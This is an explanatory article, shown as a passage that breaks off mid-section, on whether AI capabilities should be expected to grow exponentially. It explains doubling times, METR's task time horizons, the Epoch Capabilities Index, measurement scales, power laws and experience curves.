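# Is exponential growth the default expectation for AI capabilities, and why do doubling times differ between kinds of task?

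## Background: exponential growth, doubling times and the time horizon

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) assume that the capability of AI systems grows exponentially and will keep doing so unless something stops it. Forecasters use this assumption to predict dates, such as the year when an AI system could finish a month-long software project by itself. Judging the assumption requires some elementary mathematics, mainly the idea of a doubling time, and a way to measure what an AI system can do. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses capability in hours of human work.

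### Exponential growth and its doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant proportional rate. However large it has become, it gains the same percentage every month. If x is the quantity, t is time and k is the proportional rate, then

dx/dt = kx, and so x(t) = x₀·e^(kt),

where x₀ is the value at the start and e is about 2.718. The doubling time T is the time the quantity takes to double. Setting x(t + T) = 2x(t) gives e^(kT) = 2, and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

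T = ln 2 / k ≈ 0.693 / k.

Neither x₀ nor t appears in the answer, so a doubling takes as long late in the process as at the beginning. A quantity with k = 0.1 per month doubles about every seven months and multiplies by about 3.3 in a year. Exponential growth can also be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". Savings at 2% interest, for example, grow exponentially with a doubling time of about 35 years.

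Taking logarithms to base 2 of the solution gives log₂ x = log₂ x₀ + t/T, a straight line with slope 1/T. Charts of exponential growth therefore usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal steps upward multiply the quantity by the same factor. The growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Multiplying every value by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so measurements that are three times too high at every date still give the right doubling time.

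The table compares exponential growth with three alternatives. Linear growth adds a fixed amount in each period. Superexponential growth has a doubling time that keeps getting shorter. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. All four curves start at 1 and reach 2 after one year. In the superexponential column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The S-curve is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 20.

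| Years | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 29 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 415 | 16 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | about 40,000 | 19 |

In the first year, the columns are too close to tell apart with slightly noisy data. Linear growth is distinguishable by year two, but the other three columns are still within about 15% of one another. At year four, the other two are still within a factor of two of the exponential, but after that they diverge rapidly. The superexponential column's doubling times (12 months, 10.8 months, 9.7 months and so on) add up to exactly ten years, so the formula gives an infinite value at year ten, which no real quantity can reach.

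The early part of an S-curve holds almost no information about its ceiling. The research non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) gives this as one reason for not fitting such a curve to its own data. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that with only the left side of a logistic curve, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

### How AI capability came to have a growth curve

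Until recently, there was no obvious measure of AI capability to plot over time. Researchers compared AI models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. These scores can't exceed 100%, so they have to level off even if the underlying ability keeps growing. Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve, and every 2019 model scores zero on a test hard enough for a 2025 model, so no single test covers the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

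*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, proposed a scale that avoids both problems. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it, then finds the task length at which a given AI system succeeds half the time. The paper credits the idea of rating AI by human time to Richard Ngo, who wrote about it in 2023, and cites similar concepts in earlier reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra.

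The procedure begins with a collection of tasks, 170 in the original paper and 228 in the later version. Nearly all come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. One of the shortest is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, with the goal of making it 30 times faster.

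METR then times skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, as they do the tasks for pay. The original paper drew on more than 800 of these timed attempts. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If a task has no usable attempts, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks rely on such estimates.

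Next, AI systems attempt the same tasks several times each, with software around the model that lets it run commands and see the results. Every run counts as a success or a failure. For each AI system, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (log₂ h − log₂ t).

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The left side is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. The fit gives β and h. The success-length slope, β, is how much the log-odds fall each time t doubles, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so p = 50%. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate, and METR also publishes the 80% horizon.

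The last step is to plot each system's horizon, on a logarithmic axis, against its release date and draw a line through the points. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The method doesn't force the points onto a straight line, so if they fall on one, that is a finding. On software tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's current figure as about 3.6 months.

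### A worked example

METR's time horizons for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as relayed at the time in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The logistic curve has only two free parameters, so these two figures determine the whole curve.

The horizon h, where the success rate is 50% and the log-odds are zero, is 137 minutes. At 25 minutes the success rate is 80%, so the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Going from 25 to 137 minutes multiplies the task length by 5.48, which is 2.45 doublings, so the slope β is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.56 per doubling. A one-hour task is 1.19 doublings shorter than the horizon, so its log-odds are about 0.67 and its predicted success rate is 66%. An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than the horizon, and its predicted success rate is 26%.

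If a later model has twice the horizon and the same slope, its whole curve sits one doubling to the right, and its predicted success rate on an eight-hour task is 39%. Another doubling of the horizon raises that to 53%. The horizon can therefore double many times while success on any particular task improves quite gradually. Coast FM's news report *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) misdescribes the chart by saying that AI is "getting twice as good" every seven months, when it is the length of task at the 50% mark that doubles.

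The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a great deal. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a person is a fairly good but imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI system.

### What the time horizon does not measure

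The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a human, and the most common mistake is to read it as how long an AI system can work on its own. METR reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go where a person would write and revise. GPT-5 therefore does not spend 2 hours 17 minutes on a task that takes a person that long. Leaving a system running for a weekend also does not show that it has a two-day horizon.

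A task also counts as long only if it is a single connected piece of work. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suspects that time horizons may therefore start to break down as a concept once they reach several weeks of work. Her reason is that most projects that take months can be divided fairly well among several people, while debugging one failing test is almost impossible to divide.

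A time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs AI can do. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of anybody's job, mainly because the test tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a score that a program can compute, whereas much paid work involves other people and goals that no program can check. The people whose times set the scale are also new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so a "two-hour task" is closer to two hours for a new hire than for an experienced employee. When the best horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pointed out that people were still writing emails, even though most emails take less than an hour to write.

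Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, returned to these misreadings in a research note for METR (2026). Some tasks are worth handing over only at a success rate of 98% or more, far above the 50% mark. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation. Even if a system needs human help half as often, Kwa expects its failures to be more complicated, so each one takes more human labour to fix.

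The note also warns against reading the numbers too precisely. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The intervals have widened because models now solve most of the tasks, leaving few hard ones to tell capable models apart. The estimates have also become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

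Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons they are calculated from. Most of the error in the horizons comes from which tasks are in the collection and how long people took to do them. This error pushes every model's horizon in the same direction, which shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The check could not test whether METR's stronger experts tended to get the harder tasks, in which case the error would grow with task length and change the slope.

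Doubling the time a task takes humans may not add the same amount of difficulty at every point on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

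### The question in two parts

The default expectation for AI capability is the forecast to hold before seeing specific evidence that growth will speed up, slow down or stop. A good fit to past data cannot by itself show that exponential growth is the right default, because an exponential, a superexponential and an S-curve can all match the same early data and later differ by a factor of a thousand. Choosing between them also requires reasons to expect one shape over the others.

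The other question is whether AI has one doubling time or many. METR's chart covers software and closely related work, and its slope may not hold for tasks such as driving a car or running an office. If the time horizon doubles every four months for one kind of task and every twelve months for another, then after three years the first horizon has grown 512-fold and the second eightfold, so a single doubling time could not describe both.

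## What it means to say that a capability grows exponentially

Whether a capability grows exponentially depends on the unit of measurement, and for most measures of AI the unit is a matter of choice. The same is true of pitch on a piano. If someone plays the A keys from left to right, one per second, they move up the keyboard by twelve keys each second, while the frequency of the notes doubles each second, from 110 hertz to 220, 440 and 880. The rise in pitch is linear in keys and exponential in hertz, and neither description is more correct than the other.

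A change of scale can do this to any quantity that only ever rises. Let c be the quantity and τ(c) the date on which it reaches the level c. Now define a new scale by

u = 2^(τ(c)/T).

Any quantity that keeps rising can be put on a new scale where its value at time t is u = 2^(t/T). On that scale it doubles every T months, and T can be any positive number. A growing child's height, for example, can be rescaled to double every week or to grow linearly. "AI capability grows exponentially" therefore means only that capability is rising, unless someone names the scale and gives a reason for choosing it other than the shape of the resulting curve.

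### Which scales allow doubling

Measurement theory classifies scales by which properties of their numbers are meaningful and which are convention. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which can scratch which, and the gap in hardness between corundum at 9 and diamond at 10 is far larger than between any other neighbours, though every such gap counts as one point. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are meaningful too, but the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length or money, also has a true zero.

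| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | Claims about growth that make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness | Any that keep the order | It is rising |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | New unit and new zero (x → ax + b) | It gains the same amount every year, or each year's gain is twice the last |
| Ratio | Metres, dollars | New unit (x → ax) | It doubles every seven months |

Doubling makes sense only in the last row. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number of degrees, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, does not.

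Even on a ratio scale, the doubling time depends on which quantity is measured. If the side of a square doubles every year, its area doubles every six months. More generally, raising a quantity to the power p divides its doubling time by p. Two people can therefore measure the same progress on different valid ratio scales and agree that it is exponential, but report different doubling times.

### Testing the candidates

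Solving twice as many benchmark problems doesn't necessarily show twice the ability, which is what people want to measure. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the larger GPT-5 mini scored 19%, more than double. On a mock version of an American school contest, GPT-5 mini scored 78%, and no later model can double that, however much better it gets. The size of an improvement also depends on whether we count successes or errors. A model that goes from 90% to 95% has improved its score by an eighteenth and halved its errors.

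Chess ratings in the Elo system have no upper limit, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, whether the players are rated 1,200 and 800 or 2,800 and 2,400. Differences between ratings therefore have a consistent meaning, but the zero point is arbitrary, so a player rated 2,400 is not twice as good as one rated 1,200. Converting each rating to 10^(rating/400) gives a ratio scale, on which the value doubles about every 120 points. A chess program that gains 60 points a year therefore doubles its odds against any fixed opponent about every two years. Those odds grow exponentially, but a program with thousand-to-one odds against a grandmaster does not necessarily understand chess a thousand times better.

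Cost per task, the price of having an AI system do some fixed piece of work, is measured in dollars and so has a true zero. Computing power can stand in for dollars. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, halving every 4.6 months. This estimate is very uncertain, and ranges from no fall at all to a fiftyfold one depending on the family of models used. Falling costs show how fast existing abilities become cheaper, but they miss the arrival of new ones because a task has no price until some system can do it.

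The time horizon passes the test more easily, because eight hours is twice four hours. Errors that multiply every horizon by the same factor don't change the doubling time, because they are equivalent to a change of unit.

### How the ECI is built

The most ambitious attempt at a general measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues' paper. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

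score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. The slope α, which differs between benchmarks, determines how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. (Epoch AI now lists 41 benchmarks.) No single benchmark spans the whole range of models, but the benchmarks' ranges overlap. If the models that score 90% on one benchmark score only 20% on another, the second must be harder, and a chain of such comparisons connects the weakest models with the strongest.

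The formula uses only the difference C − D, so adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. Multiplying them all by 10 and dividing every slope by 10 doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a scale arbitrarily, and they gave WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.97. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the scores to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is 35% higher than Claude's on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, but these percentages are meaningless because they depend on the arbitrary choice of scale.

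Differences between scores are easier to defend, but they depend on the formula. According to Epoch AI's guide to the index, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The two steps are equal because of the logistic curve σ. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 73% to 88% counts as another. Ho and colleagues chose this curve because it is simple and because benchmark scores tend to trace an S-shape as models improve. A different S-shaped curve would space the models somewhat differently, so the ECI is closer to an ordinal scale than an interval scale unless one accepts the logistic curve. Epoch AI has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified error bars according to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, but the index still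 has no true zero.

### A straight line and an exponential for the same progress

The best models' capability has risen in roughly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year on the original scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. A reader who sees only the first chart will probably think of steady progress, and one who sees only the second will think of an explosion. The two charts are compatible, and the formulas show why. In terms of log-odds, the ECI's formula is

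ln(score / (1 − score)) = α · (C − D),

while METR's is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (log₂ h − log₂ t).

These are the same equation, with the logarithm of the time horizon h in place of capability and the logarithm of the human time t in place of difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the scores, while METR measures how long the tasks take people. If log₂ h gains the same amount every year, h doubles at regular intervals. The ECI corresponds to log₂ h, so linear growth in the ECI is the counterpart of exponential growth in the time horizon. Whether an exponential or some other curve better describes the software record is a separate, empirical question.

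Ho and colleagues also worked out the exchange rate. They took the models that had both a capability score and a time horizon, fitted a line to about 60% of them, chosen at random, and checked it on the rest. The result, with h in minutes, was

h = e^(3.69·C − 4.58).

Each doubling of the time horizon therefore takes about 0.19 units of capability. On the public index, Epoch AI estimated at launch that a doubling takes roughly 5 points. The table applies the formula to five models from the paper.

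| Model | Capability score | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 3 hours 1 minute |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score rises by about two thirds while the time horizon grows 48-fold. The formula is only approximate, and the table's figure for GPT-5 is about a third higher than the 2 hours 17 minutes METR measured. When the score rises by 0.55 units a year, the horizon multiplies by 7.6 annually and doubles every 4.1 months. The confidence interval for the trend alone gives a doubling time of between 3.4 and 5 months.

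The line accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85). That fit is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because any two measures that rise with release date will correlate. Still, the index does better than most single benchmarks. The median R² was 0.62 among the 18 benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified did worse than predicting the average horizon for every model, even though its tasks, which are real software bugs, might seem the natural match for METR's.

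A change of pace is visible on both scales. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend in capability to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. By their formula, the doubling time fell from 6.4 months to 3.3. Comparing slopes requires an interval scale but no true zero, so an index is enough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on such a comparison. According to EconoTimes, in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on an index called AECI have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. This does not mean that the models became 1.9 times as capable, because the figure compares slopes.

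### When doublings are unequal steps

METR's formula uses log₂ t as a task's difficulty, which assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 8 hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line from log time to difficulty with a flexible curve, which could bend anywhere but never go down, and fitted it to the results.

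Their fuller model gives each task a difficulty made up of three parts: what the curve predicts from the time a human takes, an amount shared by related tasks (the 228 tasks fall into 79 such groups), and a remainder specific to the task. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts by the same AI system at the same task to end the same way. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are, so a researcher learns much less from a sixth attempt at one task than from a first attempt at another.

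The fitted curve is close to a straight line except for a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An AI system with a 15-minute horizon should therefore be only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it was at every task length they examined.

A flexible curve will always fit the data it was made from more closely than a straight line, so the real test is how well it predicts new results. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task groups, fitted their models to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Their models were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was in predictions for GPT-4-era systems, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these systems' revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the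 old and new curves are nearly the same.

This can make the doubling time change even when the pace of AI research stays the same. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the whole stretch from 2 to 30 minutes adds only as much difficulty as one doubling does elsewhere. Going from 2 minutes to 30 is 3.9 doublings of human time. If AI ability improves at a steady pace that doubles the horizon every seven months on the rest of the scale, the horizon will cross this stretch in seven months instead of 27. The measured doubling time would drop to 1.8 months and then return to seven.

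METR's published chart has no such burst. Nguyen and Fithian's model also estimates each system's ability as a number with no unit, before any conversion into human time. When they rescaled and shifted these abilities to fit on METR's chart, the points landed almost exactly on METR's own (R² = 0.996), closer than their revised time horizons did. An ability estimate draws on a system's results on all the tasks, so a flat stretch in one part of the scale has little effect on it. METR's chart is therefore an excellent record of ability, but a less accurate record of task length in the region where the two don't rise in step.

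Nguyen and Fithian state that they do not challenge the exponential trend, and their results do not overturn it, but they clarify what it consists of. Ability, like the ECI, has an arbitrary zero and unit, so the straight line in ability means that ability rises by equal amounts in equal times. The doubling appears only when ability is converted into hours. Over most of METR's range, each equal gain in ability corresponds to about one more doubling of task length, a relationship that depends on the tasks as much as on AI.

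METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the curve should stay straight beyond them. It could flatten again, which would make the time horizon shoot up, or steepen, which would make it stall. The upper end of the existing scale is also weak. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR now warns that its tasks can't give reliable horizons above 16 hours. If the horizon's doubling time changes in that range, it will be hard to tell whether the pace of AI progress has changed or the relationship between task length and difficulty has.

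### The case for human time

The main argument for still plotting hours, rather than ability alone, is that nobody knows what a unit of ability amounts to in practice. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear, and it aimed to express what AI systems can do in terms of what people can do. Readers can understand "tasks that take a person a day" without a table of models, but they need one to interpret "two more units of capability".

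Human time is also connected to money. Employers pay for work by the hour, so at a given wage a task that takes ten times as long costs ten times as much. This makes it matter much less that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. A company that hands a 30-minute job to an AI system saves ten times as much labour as it would with a 3-minute job, even if the longer job is hardly harder for the system. Forecasters need equal steps in difficulty to predict when the next gain will come, but hours are a better measure of how much work that gain would cover. Hours also apply to quite different kinds of work, so a doubling time for mathematics and one for driving can at least refer to the same quantity. And the length of an hour doesn't change when new models and benchmarks appear, while Epoch AI notes that a model's ECI can shift slightly as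 new results come in, even if nobody has retested the model.

The defence holds only where human time predicts how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for such a scale: the tasks must represent the work people care about; one number for each task and one for each AI system must explain most of how the systems perform on the tasks; the human times must be accurate and mean the same thing from task to task; they must predict AI success; and they must do so evenly along the scale. The study tests only the last two conditions and assumes the others. On METR's software tasks, human time is a strong predictor overall, despite the flat stretch. But when METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time had little relation to AI success, and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak relation across a broad range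 of paid work. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the best measure for robots may be something other than human time.

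## The argument that exponential growth is the default

Measured in human working hours, AI's ability at software tasks has grown roughly exponentially. To treat exponential growth as the default, a forecaster also needs a reason to expect capability to grow that way. People usually give one of two reasons, often without distinguishing them. One is that capability grows in proportion to itself, as money does when it earns interest. The other, which the researcher Daniel Eth set out in 2025, is that capability is a power-law function of its inputs, which grow exponentially.

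### Growth in proportion to itself

A pigeon population grows in proportion to its size because every pair of pigeons can breed. *Almost all growth is exponential growth*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, extends this pattern to memes, bike clubs, cancers, companies and technology. The writer jokes at the end that expecting exponential improvement in AI would be "a bit crazy", and so expects only improvement in proportion to the current level, which is the same thing as exponential improvement.

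Exponential growth is growth at a constant proportional rate, so saying that capability grows in constant proportion to itself only restates the conclusion. Every growing quantity has some proportional rate at each moment, but that rate can change. A town of 1,000 people that gains 100 a year is growing at 10%, but once it has 10,000 people, the same gain is only 1%. The hard part is showing why the rate should stay constant. One reader commented that the post contains no argument for its claim, and another asked why technology should improve in proportion to its current level if ideas get harder to find.

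A reply to that question uses American steel as an example. A 1% improvement in production yields an extra 800,000 tons, and the next 1% yields 808,000, because it applies to output that already includes the first gain. This is a good reason to think that improvements multiply, but it doesn't explain why they should keep arriving at the same pace. Even according to the reply, more steel doesn't help anyone think of the next improvement.

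Reinvestment can keep the growth rate constant. *Exponential growth is the baseline*, an essay from the blog The Roots of Progress, describes a hypothetical economy that invests 10% of its output in growth each year and gets back 1.3 units for every unit invested. The net gain is 0.3 units per unit invested, or 3% of output, so the economy grows by 3% a year as long as both numbers stay the same. The return could change even if people choose to keep reinvesting the same share, because they can't choose what they get back.

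Even a slight drift in the return makes a great difference. Suppose that a quantity x feeds its own growth according to

dx/dt = k·x^φ.

If φ is exactly 1, x grows exponentially. If x starts at 1 and k is set so that x doubles every year, x reaches 1,024 after ten years. With the same k but φ at 0.9, x reaches only about 194, and its doubling time keeps getting longer. With φ at 1.1, x reaches about 135,000 after ten years and becomes infinite in the fifteenth. Economists call the requirement that φ be exactly 1 a knife-edge condition. A report on economic growth from the foundation Open Philanthropy reviewed models in which growth feeds itself and found that most produce lasting exponential growth only under such a condition, usually with no reason why the parameter should have the required value. One model from 2020 avoids this problem because new firms appear at just the rate needed to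 absorb the excess returns to research, but it also implies that a ban on new firms would make output infinite in finite time.

AI systems can increase future capabilities by earning money that pays for their successors and by helping with AI research. Neither guarantees a constant growth rate, and a strong enough effect would make growth superexponential. The argument from proportional growth is therefore weak without a separate account of how much each gain in capability contributes to further gains.

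### From growing inputs to growing capability

Eth made the argument in a thread on X to explain the straight line on METR's chart, and Noosphere89 (2025) reposted it on LessWrong in *Exponential increase is the default (assuming it increases at all)*. Its premises are that the output of technological progress generally scales as a power law of its inputs, and that the inputs to AI, such as investment, computing power and researchers, are growing roughly exponentially. The argument doesn't require AI capability to speed up its own growth.

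A power law has the form

y = B·x^a,

where x is the input, y is the output, and B and a are constants. Doubling x always multiplies y by 2^a, whether x is small or large. Taking logarithms gives ln y = ln B + a·ln x, which is a straight line when both axes of a chart are logarithmic. Differentiating with respect to time gives

(1/y)·dy/dt = a·(1/x)·dx/dt.

The left side is the output's proportional growth rate, and the right side is a times the input's proportional growth rate. If x grows at a constant rate g, then y grows at the constant rate a·g, so the output's doubling time is ln 2/(a·g), which is the input's doubling time divided by a.

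The table shows inputs that quadruple every year, so that they double every six months, and the output for two values of a.

| Year | Inputs | Output if a = 0.5 | Output if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 512 |

Both outputs grow exponentially, with doubling times of twelve months and four months. The same spending can therefore produce different doubling times in task families that respond to it differently. With several inputs, each adds its own term to the output's growth rate. If y = B·x^a·z^b, then the growth rate of y is a times the growth rate of x plus b times the growth rate of z.

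Exponential growth does not depend on the exact value of a. If its true value is 0.55 instead of 0.5, growth is still exponential, only somewhat faster. The growth rate of the inputs does have to be constant, and if it halves, so does the growth rate of the output. Why the inputs have grown so steadily, and whether they can continue to, are separate questions.

The power law is hard to establish because any two exponential trends fit one perfectly. If x = e^(gt) and y = e^(mt), then t = ln x/g, and substituting gives y = x^(m/g). This holds even if x has no effect on y. If restaurant meals and doctoral degrees both grow exponentially in a country, degrees are a power law of meals. AI capability and spending have risen together, so a chart of one against the other over the years can't show that spending produces capability by a power law. Better evidence comes from cases where the input changes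 independently of time.

### Experience curves

The oldest evidence for a power law comes from factories. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane falls as a power of the number built so far:

C = B·Q^(−w),

where C is the cost of one unit and Q is cumulative production. Every doubling of Q cuts the cost by the same percentage. If w is 0.32, for example, the cut is 20%. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing. Engineers call this relation Wright's law, or an experience curve.

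Wright's law contains no dates. The general form of Moore's law, by contrast, has the cost falling at a constant rate over time, C = B·e^(−mt), however much anyone builds. (The original Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws become the same if production grows exponentially. Putting Q = Q₀·e^(gt) into Wright's law gives

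C = B·Q₀^(−w)·e^(−wgt),

which is Moore's law with m = w·g. This is Eth's argument with cost as the output. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then the cost falls by about 7% a year.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested both laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. They fitted each law to the data up to a given year, then compared its forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind, because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Each technology's cost also fell at close to the rate given by Sahal's formula, which is the product of the technology's w and its production growth.

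This is good evidence that exponential improvement is common, and not only in computing, but weaker evidence that production drives it. If solar production suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues could not tell the laws apart because their database had too few technologies whose production had not grown exponentially. The data also concern the cost of making the same product, while AI capability means doing things that earlier systems could not do at any price.

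### Scaling laws and the time horizon

AI developers can vary an input on purpose, which removes the problem of shared trends. When they train models of different sizes by the same method at about the same time, the error in predicting text falls smoothly as computing power and data increase. These relations, known as scaling laws, are close to power laws over wide ranges. But a power law for a model's error in predicting text doesn't imply a power law for its time horizon.

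In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the time horizon as a function of "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute, and that training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total. Since the horizon and total compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they deduce that the horizon is a power law of effective compute. At OpenAI, the horizon and total compute grew at nearly the same rate, which would put the exponent near 1 if total research and training compute is the only input.

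That deduction doesn't independently support Eth's argument, because it starts from the exponential growth of the horizon, which Eth wants to explain. Whitfill and colleagues ran a more useful experiment on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share nearly the same training methods but differ greatly in training compute. If the power law holds, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

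The horizons for Llama came directly from tests on METR's tasks, though these tests were less careful than usual. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the horizons for Qwen from benchmark scores. Across 30 data points, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark (a partial R² of 0.906). The largest amount of compute was about 10,000 times the smallest, but the points began to level off at the top of this range.

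The levelling may come from how Meta trained the models. All three Llama models learned from the same text, so the largest had unusually little text for its size and used its compute less efficiently. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same prediction error, the R² rose to 0.949. They still don't consider the result decisive, because it comes from only two model families and some of the curvature remained.

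This is the most direct evidence for Eth's power law in AI, because the relationship can't be explained by both quantities simply rising over time. But it covers only one input. Much of AI progress comes from better algorithms, and no one can test their effect by training a family of models that vary in the number of ideas used.

### The economics of ideas

Economists study how research effort turns into better technology with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

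dA/dt = θ·L^λ·A^φ.

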